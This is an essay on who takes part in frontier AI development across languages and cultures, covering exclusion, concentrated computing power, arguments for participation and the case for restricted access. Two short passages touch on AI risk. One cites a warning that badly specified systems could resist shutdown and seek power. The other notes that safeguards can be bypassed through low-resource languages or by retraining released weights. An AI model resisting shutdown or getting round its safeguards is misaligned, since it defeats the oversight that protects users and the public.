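# Participation in AI safety and development across languages and cultures, and the communities left out of frontier work

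## Taking part in AI work and being left out of it

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The companies choose what text a system learns from, which requests it refuses and when to release it. Those choices affect people in almost every country, very few of whom had any part in making them. Researchers, governments and companies disagree about who else should take part and how, partly because "participation" can mean anything from filling in a survey to owning a model.

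Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and to the work of building them. Each system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters) that a training program adjusts until the model predicts text, images or sound well. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. They then pay people to label, rate and correct its answers, and train it again on those judgements. Before release, the developer and sometimes outside experts check the model for dangerous abilities and failures, which is called pre-deployment testing. Outsiders already contribute to the first two stages by writing the text and labelling the answers, but few of them make any decisions.

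### Four degrees of participation

The usual way of grading participation comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defined participation as a redistribution of power towards people whom political and economic processes leave out, and ranked eight forms of it by how far citizens determine the result. Arnstein did not count the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, as participation, because officials use them to win support or to "cure" the participants. She classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because people may hear, speak and advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens begin to gain power at the sixth rung, partnership, where they negotiate with officials. At the top two rungs, delegated power and citizen control, they hold most of the decision-making seats or run the programme themselves.

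Her own cases suggest some caution about judging a project's worth by its rung. In New Haven, officials told 300 residents that their meeting was an example of "participation in planning", then asked for a show of hands on whether anyone favoured a health clinic. In Denver, planners had assumed that poor residents needed lessons in how to shop. The residents explained that the overpriced local stores also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. Officials consulted people in both cities, but the consultation changed the plan only in Denver, where nothing in the procedure obliged the planners to listen.

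Participation in AI needs a slightly different scale, because a developer can use people's labour and data without asking their opinion. Four degrees of participation cover most cases.

| Degree | What the participant does | Who decides | Nearest rungs on Arnstein's ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | Answers surveys, joins workshops, comments on drafts | The developer | Consultation, placation |
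| Contributing labour or data | Labels examples, translates, records speech, writes text that a model learns from | The developer | Any rung |
| Sharing decisions | Negotiates or votes on what to build, which data to use, when to release | Developer and participants together | Partnership, delegated power |
| Owning the result | Holds the data or the model and sets the terms of its use | The participants | Citizen control |

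Contributing labour is hard to place in any such ranking. Arnstein noted that officials could employ poor residents at any of the eight rungs, sometimes for their skills and sometimes to silence them. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures that underlies much of modern image recognition, as an example from AI. Hundreds of thousands of people took the photographs, and workers on an online piecework site labelled them. Both groups contribute to every product built on the collection, often without knowing it. A labeller may therefore contribute far more to a system than someone who attends a workshop, but have less say over it.

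In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) compared nine traditions, from user-centred design to theories of deliberation, to build a spectrum of participation from consulting people to letting them own the project. They then placed 80 self-described participatory AI papers on this spectrum and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them. Most projects consulted people about particular settings of a system and left the main design decisions to the researchers. Many of the researchers had hoped to involve people more but ran short of time and money, and some used substitutes for the people concerned, including algorithms.

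*Voices in the Loop* (2026), a more recent count, maps 131 documented projects and lists 39 as community-led, the largest group, and only 6 as public consultation. Part of the difference between the two counts must come from their samples, since the earlier one covers research papers and this one covers publicly documented projects. The map also records participation in model training 16 times and in model development 9 times, less often than in agenda-setting, evaluation or oversight. So even a community-led project may not involve the community in developing or training the model it relies on. *Participatory AI* (2025), a survey of earlier work in the field, reports that most efforts start after developers have fixed the core architecture.

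There is no agreed standard for what makes participation meaningful, a problem Birhane, Isaac and colleagues criticized in *Power to the People?* (2022). Companies can use the word for activities that change nothing, which Sloane and colleagues call "participation-washing". When a developer calls a system participatory, it is worth asking which of the four degrees they mean.

### Three kinds of exclusion

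People can also be left out in different ways. Information about a system may be kept secret from them, they may be denied use of it, or they may have no say over it.

Developers usually keep information about frontier models secret. The United Nations panel found that only developers have a full view of their models, and that government experts mostly receive the test results developers choose to share. Some countries have set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced systems and study their risks. Staff at these institutes can learn more about the models without the public being told much.

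Denial happens when a company or a state withholds or withdraws a system. Developers' two main alternatives are to publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone may download and run, or to offer structured access, where people use the system through controlled channels and the provider vets both users and uses. Under structured access, the provider can cut a user off. Developers cannot take back weights they have released, which is why the United Nations panel says open-weight models offer an advantage to countries that want independence. For the same reason, developers cannot step in when someone misuses an open-weight model.

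Private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, which leaves people outside those firms without a voice. Governments are often left out too. The panel cites a United Nations count of 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Here, "Global South" means the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia that have little part in building frontier AI. Some authors prefer "Global Majority", including Okolo and Raji (2026), whose *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* defines it partly by economic marginalisation and race.

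Fixing one kind of exclusion may not fix the others. An open-weight release gives access to anyone with a large enough computer, but without revealing the training data or giving them a say in the next model. A member of an advisory board has some say but may have no access at all.

An invented but ordinary example is a Swahili speaker in Nairobi who labels chatbot answers for a contractor by day and uses a chatbot in the evening. Nobody has ever asked her how the job or the chatbot should work. She participates in AI by contributing labour. If the company surveyed her about how the chatbot should address older people, it would also be consulting her. Sharing decisions would take more, such as a binding vote for labellers on the rules they label by. She would own part of the result if she and her colleagues held the labelled data and licensed it to the company on their own terms.

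The chatbot works on her phone, so she is not excluded by denial of access, at least for now. But she faces secrecy, because she cannot find out which model her labels went into or whether anyone tested it in Swahili. She also has no voice. If the chatbot helped someone write a mobile-money scam in Swahili, she might be among the first to notice, but she would have no way to tell anyone who could fix it. The United Nations panel thinks existing safeguards may not fit this kind of misuse.

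### How concentrated the work is

The panel's figures for 2025 show the scale of the imbalance. "Notable" models are those that are especially important to the field, and a cluster is a large group of linked chips, the kind developers need for training.

| | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of the computing power of the 500 largest known clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

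Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live in the countries in the last column. Chinese institutions produced about a third of the models although China held 15% of the computing power, so hardware alone does not determine who can build them. An earlier Stanford University count, reported for Euronews in *Which country is winning the race to be the world's AI leader?* (Davies, 2025), found 40 notable models from the United States, 15 from China and 3 from Europe in 2024. If the two counts used similar rules, China has been catching up and everyone else has stayed far behind. The panel's list of known computing clusters omits any that their owners keep secret, and its count of models depends on a judgement about which ones are "notable".

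AI work is also concentrated within the leading countries. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, according to the United Nations panel, and one company holds at least 80% of the world market at several steps of the supply chain: ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC for making those chips, and Nvidia for designing them. The panel judges that most states, even many with advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

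### What keeps people out

**Computing power.** A researcher with a good idea about large models usually needs a computing cluster to test it, and the table above shows where the clusters are. Okolo and Raji add that the United States hosts almost half of the world's data centres. Internet access is also limited. In Africa, 37% of people use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide and 27% in low-income countries. Poor connections hamper local data collection as much as model training.

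Researchers publish most AI papers in English, and developers train models mostly on English text. By OpenAI's count, English made up about 93% of the words in the training text for GPT-3, its 2020 model. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the United Nations panel cites an estimate that just over 1,000 of them have the social and digital foundations for real inclusion in AI. The rest are clear cases of low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training and testing models. A language can be low-resource even if tens of millions of people speak it. Researchers call the resulting difference in a model's ability or safety between well-covered languages and others the language gap. The evidence about AI's effects that informs policy also comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings.

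Okolo and Raji report that many of the top universities for AI degrees are in the United States and Britain, and that many of the courses are in English. Universities in the Global South have added their own courses, but often lack the hardware or specialist staff for advanced work. Graduates then move abroad. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent does so, but it covers all countries together and is little guide to the rate for Kenya or Peru. But Bangalore, São Paulo, Johannesburg and Lagos now appear on lists of growing AI hubs.

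Researchers find collaborators and employers at a handful of conferences, most of them held in North America or Europe, and visa refusals keep some people from attending. In November 2019 the BBC reported that Canada had refused visas to more than a dozen African researchers who planned to attend NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, in Vancouver. African researchers had also been refused visas before the Montreal meeting a year earlier. The organisers of ICLR, another leading conference, chose Addis Ababa for 2020, but the pandemic pushed the meeting online, and ICLR first met in Africa in 2023, in Kigali. These cases are several years old and don't show how many people are kept away.

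Training a prominent model already costs millions of dollars, and Okolo and Raji cite a 2024 projection that the cost would reach a billion by 2027. Few universities anywhere can afford that, and the United Nations panel suggests that coalitions of countries may have to pool their money, data and energy. Smaller sums matter for more modest kinds of participation, such as consultation. Sloane and colleagues observed that companies may pay for consultation while they develop a product, then expect the product to spread to new places at no extra cost, including places whose people they never consulted.

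Most of these barriers are unintended, and they reinforce one another. Firms with money attract researchers, whose results attract more money. Other barriers are deliberate, because the same model can serve both medicine and weapons research. According to *Voice and Access in AI*, a white paper from the AI governance institute GovAI, this dual use leads states with frontier AI to adopt restrictive policies. Money and training would not remove these barriers, because the people who maintain them regard them as safety measures.

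### Where the concern came from

The demand for wider participation began in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, where workers helped to design the technology they would use. This practice, called participatory design, spread to software, health care and city planning, and by 2020 a major machine-learning conference was hosting a workshop on "participatory" systems. Delgado and colleagues distinguish two reasons for participation: it may improve the result, and people affected by a technology have a right to shape it. An argument against the first reason may not apply to the second. The demand also came from research on low-resource languages. Speakers of African languages had few tools for translation or speech recognition, and commercial developers had little reason to make them. African researchers formed collectives such as Masakhane, which dates from 2019, to build the data and models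 themselves.

In the 2000s, only a few dozen people were concerned with AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Many were connected with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford or a small institute in California, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argued in English on web forums, above all LessWrong, which opened in 2009. The field later grew around companies in London and San Francisco. Newcomers had to learn its vocabulary from long blog posts, and it helped to live near the people who wrote them. The early writers worried chiefly about what a very capable system might do no matter who ran it, and some concluded that many competing developers would be more dangerous than a few careful ones. They were studying model risk, harm that comes from what a system is capable of. Participatory designers had mostly studied deployment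 risk, harm that comes from how and where people use a system, for which local knowledge is clearly useful.

Three views have grown out of these histories. The first is that people of many languages and cultures should take part in frontier AI work and in making it safe. The second is that frontier work is safer when only a few groups do it and everyone else has carefully managed access. The third favours AI sovereignty, the ability of a state or community to build, run or choose AI systems without another's permission. Its supporters want communities to make their own systems instead of asking to take part in someone else's. Supporters of the three views disagree on four questions of fact: whether leaving out languages and cultures makes AI less safe, what happens when groups build powerful systems in isolation from one another, what participants in existing multilingual projects actually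 decided, and whether international bodies give excluded countries influence or only let them attend.

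## The case for participation across languages and cultures

People who want wider participation in AI usually argue both that it would produce better results and that people have a right to a say. Encode Justice (2025), an advocacy group, wrote that the Global South's experience of informal economies and of cultural and linguistic bias could help make AI systems safer, and that including the Global South would make international agreements more legitimate. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, listed the expertise that these countries could offer and raised the ethical problem of shutting most of the world out of decisions that affect it. The two arguments have different premises and call for different degrees of participation.

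### The argument from knowledge

The argument from knowledge concerns what builders are able to find out.

1. Whether an AI system fails depends partly on the language people use with it and the place where they use it.
2. People who speak the language and live in the place usually notice such failures first.
3. Builders have no other reliable way to learn of them.
4. So builders who work without these people will miss failures, including some they would have wanted to fix.

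There is good evidence for the first premise. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, repeats the United Nations panel's finding that machine translation has mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides and confused categories of disease. Someone who tested the same system only in English would have missed these errors. Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, adds that local institutions matter as much as language. A transparency report does very little to protect people where courts, regulators and journalists can't act on it.

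Standard tests may miss these problems. In *A new writing series*, which introduced a set of Brookings Institution essays on AI safety in the Global Majority, Okolo (2025) points out that two tests of language models, TruthfulQA and SuperGLUE, rely on knowledge of American law, political history and culture. She suggests that researchers also use exams from elsewhere, such as West Africa's school-leaving certificate and Thailand's medical licensing exam. Exams mostly measure ability, but a model that does badly on Thai medicine is also likely to give Thai patients dangerous advice.

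Orembo says that civil society groups often encounter harms long before they appear in any formal report, because they work directly with communities. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), a webinar transcript, Jam Kraprayoon, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the more specific example of scam centres. Criminal networks run these centres in places like Myanmar and Cambodia, and hundreds of thousands of people work in them. Kraprayoon wants the people who test models for cybercrime to learn how these networks operate, because testers can't tell which AI abilities would help scammers unless they know what slows scammers down.

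The third premise is the weakest. A developer can hire translators, pay local testers and interview police officers without giving any of them a vote, so the argument mainly supports consulting people and paying for their labour. It supports shared decisions only where people with less power would know or reveal less, which does happen. Birhane and colleagues observe that people doing narrow, predefined tasks such as labelling often never see the larger system and have little chance to talk back to its designers. A labeller who doesn't know that a system will screen loan applications cannot warn anyone that market traders have no payslips.

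Researchers can also test the argument, for example by comparing how often one model fails in different languages. The argument would be much weaker if the failure rates were equal.

### The argument from legitimacy

The other argument concerns who may expose whom to danger.

1. Companies that build and release frontier AI put people in almost every country at some risk.
2. People who bear a serious risk have a right to a say in whether anyone takes it.
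3. Most of the people who bear this risk have no say.
4. So the companies, and the governments that let them proceed, lack the standing to take the risk on everyone's behalf, however careful they are.

Adan makes a moderate case for participation. A system released in one country can spread misinformation in any other, and the rules written by the countries that lead in AI affect everyone, so she thinks it ethically important to give other countries a say in those rules. APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) is much angrier. The forum and the Global South Alliance, another civil society coalition, addressed it to the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They say the "emerging AI order lacks legitimacy" because communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water without the power to shape the result. Better wages and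 cleaner mines would resolve only part of this complaint, because the companies would still make the decisions.

The principle is older than modern AI. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discussed physics experiments that carried a tiny chance of worldwide disaster. It objected that laboratories chose which scientists to consult and then let their personal standards determine how much risk was acceptable. Even sincere and thoughtful scientists might hold views about risk that few other people shared. The objection applies equally well to AI companies. Their experts may be the best people to estimate the chance of a disaster, but they have no special authority to decide how large a chance everyone else should accept.

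Defining "a say" is harder. Giving every affected person a veto would make it impossible to build a power station, while a mere chance to comment could be provided by a web form. Most proposals fall between the two and rely on states to speak for their people, which works badly where a government doesn't answer to them. Companies cannot fill that gap with their own workshops because, as Birhane and colleagues argue, participation organized by private actors cannot replace democratic politics, in which citizens have rights and officials are accountable to them.

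Encode Justice asks that countries see international agreements as fair, which is easier to achieve. Countries are more likely to keep an agreement they think is fair, but good publicity might persuade them that it is fair without giving anyone a say.

### Why perfect tests would not be enough

Suppose a company in California builds a set of tests that catches every failure in every language and setting. The argument from knowledge would no longer support wider participation, since nobody in Nairobi could tell the company about a failure it had missed. But the argument from legitimacy would be as strong as before, because the company would still have decided alone what to build, how much of the remaining risk to accept and who should bear it.

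A legitimate decision can also cause harm. An assembly of delegates elected from every country might vote to release a medical chatbot that nobody had tested in Hausa, and the chatbot might then recommend the wrong dose to Hausa speakers.

The difference matters because better data can settle only one of the two disputes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, found a similar divide and concluded that disagreement over who should take responsibility for AI risks is largely normative. For example, whether cloud providers should answer for harm that other people's AI agents cause depends on how much weight one gives to distant causes, and more data would not settle that. The right to a say is the same kind of question, so a company cannot resolve a complaint about it by improving its test scores in Swahili.

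### What counts as safety

The scope of "AI safety" determines what people would be participating in. Orembo says that most international work concentrates on model risk, such as a system's ability to deceive its users or help make a biological weapon, while many of the harms Africans already face are deployment risks. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of finance and an automated welfare system that offers no appeal. She argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and then, unchanged, cause harm in another country.

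This dispute was already public at the time of the first summit. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, recorded that Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, used the summit to call for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in *Science*, argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate, and that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Segun, Apeagyei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, list election deepfakes, scarce computing power, disrupted jobs and environmental damage from AI among the risks for Africa.

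The Global Majority does not have one view of safety, and the five contributors to the Brookings webinar disagreed with one another about it. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, who spoke about Oceania, described much of the AI safety movement as a kind of theology about future machines. He wanted it to deal with "present damage", such as the water and electricity that data centres consume. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains African safety researchers, defined safety as preventing societal harm from frontier systems, including current risks that could grow. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted a definition broad enough to cover control of data, economic resilience and the environment. Maia Levy Daniel said Latin America had no clear definition, and that Spanish may lack a perfect translation of the term. Kraprayoon reported that the policymakers he met in Southeast Asia worried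 less about what AI might do than about missing out on it. Adding members from these regions to a safety body would therefore not reliably move its attention towards deployment risk.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, try to end the dispute by defining AI safety as preventing or reducing harm from AI. Under that definition, work on bias, misinformation and privacy belongs to AI safety as much as work on loss of control does, and people should judge each effort on its merits. The definition seems right, but a government with ten testers still has to decide what they should test. Comparing merits is difficult even for specialists. The experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were not asked how easily anyone could reduce the dangers it ranked, yet a moderate harm with a cheap remedy may deserve money before a terrible one that nobody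 knows how to prevent.

In some cases the same fault creates both kinds of risk. Kraprayoon called for localised safeguards because people may bypass existing ones by writing in a low-resource language. A model that refused to help with a cyberattack in English but agreed in Khmer would fail its Khmer users, and any attacker with a translation program could exploit it. Even a developer who cares only about model risk therefore has a reason to recruit Khmer-speaking testers.

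### Disasters that would reach everyone

Some defenders of specialised frontier work reply that the largest dangers would also reach the countries now left out. A pandemic started with an AI system's help, or a system that escaped human control, would kill people in Lima and Nairobi as well as San Francisco. Checking whether a model can help design a pathogen takes rare expertise and depends little on culture. If there are few specialists and the danger is close, putting their time into wide consultation could leave everybody worse off, including the people they consult.

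Several advocates of participation accept much of this. Orembo calls the frontier risks "legitimate concerns". In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) warn that a system with badly specified goals could resist shutdown, gather resources and seek power, with results as severe as human extinction. They also argue that repeated armed conflict and weak state institutions would worsen other effects of advanced AI in Global South countries.

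A government in the Global South has few ways to protect its people once a dangerous AI system exists. It could try to block access, but users would get round the block with virtual private networks. It could also try to restrict the data centres that run the system, but they may be in another country. Abungu and colleagues therefore want these countries to act while the technology is still in development, by appointing expert groups, forming coalitions and pressing the leading companies and Western governments.

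The reply from shared danger shows that some technical work need not wait for broad participation. It also weakens the argument from knowledge when a harm is much the same everywhere, although local people would still know best how badly a new disease might overwhelm their hospitals. But it strengthens the argument from legitimacy, because a risk to everyone gives everyone a claim to a say. People can vote on whether to build a dam without calculating its foundations, and they could likewise decide how much risk of losing control of AI they would accept and leave the measurements to specialists. Participation can still conflict with speed. Nobody has asked people whether they would give up their say for faster decisions if delay made a disaster more likely, though many might.

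### Critics who favour participation

Some of the harshest criticism of participation in AI comes from people who want more of it. Sloane and colleagues begin by describing the participation that already happens. Web users who sort pictures to prove that they are human produce labels for machine learning. People who drive with Google Maps supply the data for its traffic predictions. Workers have typed in the contents of paper receipts by hand for some apps that claim to use AI. Much of this work happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay. A campaign to include more languages could easily lead to more of it, with speakers of those languages working unpaid to improve a product that a company later sells to them.

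Participation can also be just for show. Sloane and colleagues describe how, when cities require participation workshops before approving a building project, experts can hold the workshop and then disregard what people told them. International development agencies have used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. If regulators required AI companies to consult people in the Global South, a company could comply by recording who attended and then releasing the model unchanged.

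Birhane and colleagues are more worried about co-optation, when a powerful organisation takes over a community's work or authority for its own purposes. Their oldest example is the British Empire in Africa in the 1920s, which ruled through local chiefs to make colonial power appear to have local consent. They see a similar danger for volunteers who build language data and share it freely, as Masakhane does. A company with more computing power could turn the data into a profitable product, and people might then treat the company as the authority on African languages. Birhane and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not document a case. In 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, and they took the danger seriously enough to keep the recordings from outside companies.

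Helping builders discover failures may make some communities less safe, contrary to the argument from knowledge, which treats every such discovery as a gain for safety. Birhane and colleagues note that a computer vision system used to target refugees harms them further whether or not its accuracy improves. Similarly, a community may be safer if nobody reports that the police's transcription software cannot transcribe its language.

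### Conditions for participation worth the name

Sloane and colleagues set different conditions for different kinds of participation. Developers who rely on people's labour should ask for consent, let them opt out and offer to pay them. Developers who consult people should design the process for the particular place and keep a record of how it went. Those who claim to partner with a community should share what they know and stay for the long term. Sloane and colleagues also propose a public database of design failures, including failed attempts at participation, so that others can learn from them.

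Birhane and colleagues offer 17 questions for anyone planning a project, which they intend as an aid to reflection and not as a checklist. These are among the most demanding:

- Can participants question whether the product should exist at all?
- How does the process allow for disagreement?
- Can people refuse or withdraw without harm to themselves or their community?
- What do participants own, and how do they benefit?
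- Can their views change earlier decisions, for instance by making the developer collect its data again?

The Swahili-speaking labeller in Nairobi shows how much the standards differ. If her employer obtained her consent, paid her fairly and let her turn down tasks, it would meet the terms that Sloane and colleagues set for labour. She would still own none of what she helped build and have no way to question whether the chatbot should exist.

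The stricter conditions are difficult to meet. Birhane and colleagues say that the most open-ended participation, in which a community may discard the whole project, is slow, hard to measure and rare in AI. It may also be impossible for a frontier model as things stand. Volunteer efforts such as BigScience, which trained an open multilingual model, can share decisions among people who chose to join, but thousands of communities cannot each have the power to cancel the same commercial system.

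### When cultures disagree

Even with goodwill and money, people would disagree about what they want. A chatbot has to respond when a user asks about blasphemy, homosexuality or the faults of the ruling party. If everyone must agree on its response, the talks may never end, or they may produce a model that gives only inoffensive answers. Adan reports a version of this worry among policymakers in rich countries, who expect small groups with similar members to agree sooner.

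The objection has little force against the argument from knowledge, since no culture wants its antibiotics labelled as insecticide. It also overlooks that a small group settles questions of value too. Abungu and colleagues cite a study that found GPT-3.5 Turbo expressed far more secular values than its predecessor GPT-3, and attributed the change to training on human ratings. The model took on some people's values without an international deadlock because nobody asked most of the people who would use it.

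Adan replies that exclusion postpones disagreement and makes it worse. Rich countries led the talks on the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, and she thinks both faltered partly because the countries left out came to mistrust them. The examples are imperfect, because much of the damaging opposition came from inside the rich countries. France ended the investment talks by withdrawing in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting treaty in 2012.

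One way to handle disagreement is to agree on procedures without requiring agreement on values. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, made a similar argument at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. By Orembo's account, he said that if countries align on how they test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, safety will spread with the technology. For example, countries with very different views on blasphemy could all accept a rule that developers must publish their test results.

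Orembo's report of the same meeting shows the limits of this approach. The session on safety discussed how to make national frameworks compatible but left "safety" undefined, and she fears that coordinating on an incomplete definition would spread its blind spots further. Procedures also favour some parties over others. If each state can block a decision, the group can again agree only on what every state accepts, and if the majority rules, someone must first decide whether to count states or people. Random selection avoids some of these problems. *SETI and Democracy* (2020) considers how humanity might decide whether to answer a message from space. It judges citizens' assemblies, whose members organisers draw by lot to mirror the population, a fairly efficient way to consult the public. But it finds that they lack the broad legitimacy of mass participation, and that organisers still have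 to choose which characteristics the members should mirror.

Another way is to let systems vary by place. Ramlal proposed a global definition of safety that each region would adapt. This suits manners, local law and many deployment risks. It is less clear how deep the variation could go. Abungu and colleagues argue that further training a finished model on local data does little to change the values already built into it, though they give no experimental evidence.

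Somebody must also decide what the local values are. A government that jails its critics would probably ask for a chatbot that refuses to help them, and would justify this as respect for its culture. Birhane and colleagues warn that calling a group a "community" can hide differences in power among its members. Adapting AI to local values could therefore replace the preferences of a company in California with those of a government ministry, and leave dissidents and religious minorities no better represented.

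Finally, having different rules in different countries cannot work for harms that cross borders. Adan gives the example of software for designing biological molecules. If one country failed to stop the publication of tools that help people make biological weapons, every other country would be in danger, however strict its own rules were. Countries need a common rule in such cases, but these may be the cases where they have the least time to negotiate one.

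## The case for keeping frontier work in few hands

If one careless country or company can endanger all the others, the obvious precaution is to let very few people hold the dangerous tools. People who defend restriction argue that some AI abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or designing pathogens, would let a small group do enormous harm. Every additional holder of a model, or of the methods for building one, might misuse it or lose it to a thief. They also argue that a few developers can agree to slow down when they see danger, but a hundred probably can't, and that a careful developer with a long lead can use some of that time to work on safety.

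People who hold this view would say they want to protect everyone, including those who have no part in the work, from irreversible mistakes. They can hold it without thinking that outsiders are less wise or matter less.

Proponents worry about the number of holders because each one adds a chance that a dangerous model will be misused or lost. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of such a failure per year, independently of the others. With 5 holders, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 5%. With 50 it is about 40%, and with 200 about 87%. The 1% is invented, and real failures would not be independent, since a flaw in one widely used program could expose many holders at once. How careful the holders are also matters as much as how many there are. If 200 holders each had a 0.02% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 4%, slightly lower than for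 the 5 less careful holders.

### Bostrom on openness

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gave the argument much of its present form. Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote it when the leading AI companies regularly published their methods. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas. He expected openness to do more good than harm in the near term, because it makes software cheaper and helps it spread faster.

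Bostrom was concerned about the final stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If all the competitors have the same algorithms, they differ only in data and computing power, so more of them will be close to the front. He imagined a safety mechanism that takes another six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A team two years ahead could take that time, but a team two weeks ahead would lose its lead to someone less careful. A close race would also rule out any safety measure that made the system much slower. An earlier mathematical model of an AI race, by Bostrom and two colleagues, supported the same conclusion.

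More competitors also make an agreement harder to reach. Bostrom expected at least one team in a large enough group to go ahead without safeguards. He made a similar point about weapons with the example of a destructive microbe that is cheap to make and very expensive to defend against. In a world with many independent powers, someone would eventually release it by accident, for blackmail or in a war. A smaller number of initial holders might agree on controls more easily.

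Some supporters of openness hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom replied that systems built from the same published code might share the same flaw and fail together. He accepted that openness would make one small group less likely to capture all the benefits of advanced AI, which was a stated reason for founding OpenAI.

Bostrom still saw a role for outsiders. Developers can easily see whether a system performs well but get much less feedback about whether it is safe, so they are more likely to fool themselves about safety. Outside experts could correct that bias. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and favoured letting outsiders supervise a project's plans and goals.

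His assumption that computing power is fairly widely distributed, including between countries, no longer looks right. By the United Nations panel's count, most of it is now in the United States and China. Publishing an algorithm therefore creates fewer new competitors than he feared, and helps a university in Lagos less than supporters of publication might hope. Publishing a trained model is different, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

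Restricting frontier work also helps only if the leading developers are careful, and the argument includes no way to ensure that they are. A long lead allows a developer to pause, but the developer could instead use it to enter new markets or gain political power.

### Lending the tool and keeping the file

In 2017 the debate was mostly about what to publish. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) shifted it to how people should use a model. A model's weights are information that anyone can copy, but people can use the model as a tool without having a copy. Shevlane compared this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

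Publishing only part of a dangerous system usually doesn't work. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might produce offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully. Any recipient can also pass on what the developer has shared.

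Structured access relies on two sets of controls. Controls on use determine who may use a system and for what. With GPT-3, OpenAI allowed customers to extract keywords, banned spam, and decided case by case whether to allow tools for writing social media posts. It could monitor customers and cut off those who broke the rules. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from retraining the model to remove the controls on use, or from building their own version. They work best when the model stays on the developer's computers.

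Nobody can enforce such controls on weights that anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that people can train released models further to bypass their safeguards. It recommends tiered release, with access based on risk, instead of a choice between fully open and fully closed.

Structured access can still let outside researchers study a model. Shevlane suggested that a scientist could send the developer a program that examines the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. The scientist would learn something about safety without receiving the weights.

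### The reasons given in 2026

In 2026 two leading companies and the American government acted on this reasoning. In April, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to members of the Project Glasswing programme. The company explained that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, as quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. It also said that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's makers don't know about) in critical infrastructure.

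Mythos Preview is a clear example of the dual-use dilemma, which *Voice and Access in AI*, the white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, identified as a motive for restriction. A bank's engineer and a thief could both use the model to find the same security hole, one to repair it and the other to break in. Anthropic, which did not train the model as a weapon, attributed its strength in cybersecurity to a general ability to understand and change complex software, which also makes it useful to ordinary programmers.

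Anthropic presented the restriction as a way to gain time. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes the company's plan to develop safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs, try them on a less risky model, and eventually let users deploy models of this class at scale. Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, thought that the risks were credible and that limiting access to give defenders extra time was a reasonable trade-off. The programme began with nearly 50 partners and later added about 150. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page shows that the company also limited two later versions, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, to vetted organisations.

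The American government was more concerned about foreign states. According to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would misuse powerful models. An export control order led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 for everyone, and two weeks later officials let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use it. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave access to a few partners and shared their details with the authorities.

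Anthropic supplied most of this evidence of danger, and outsiders can't easily check claims about a model they can't use. How much people outside the programme benefit depends on what the partners examine. If the partners repair a flaw in a common operating system, users in Accra are safer too, but they may never look at a mobile-money service that operates only in Ghana.

### Weights, use and a voice in decisions

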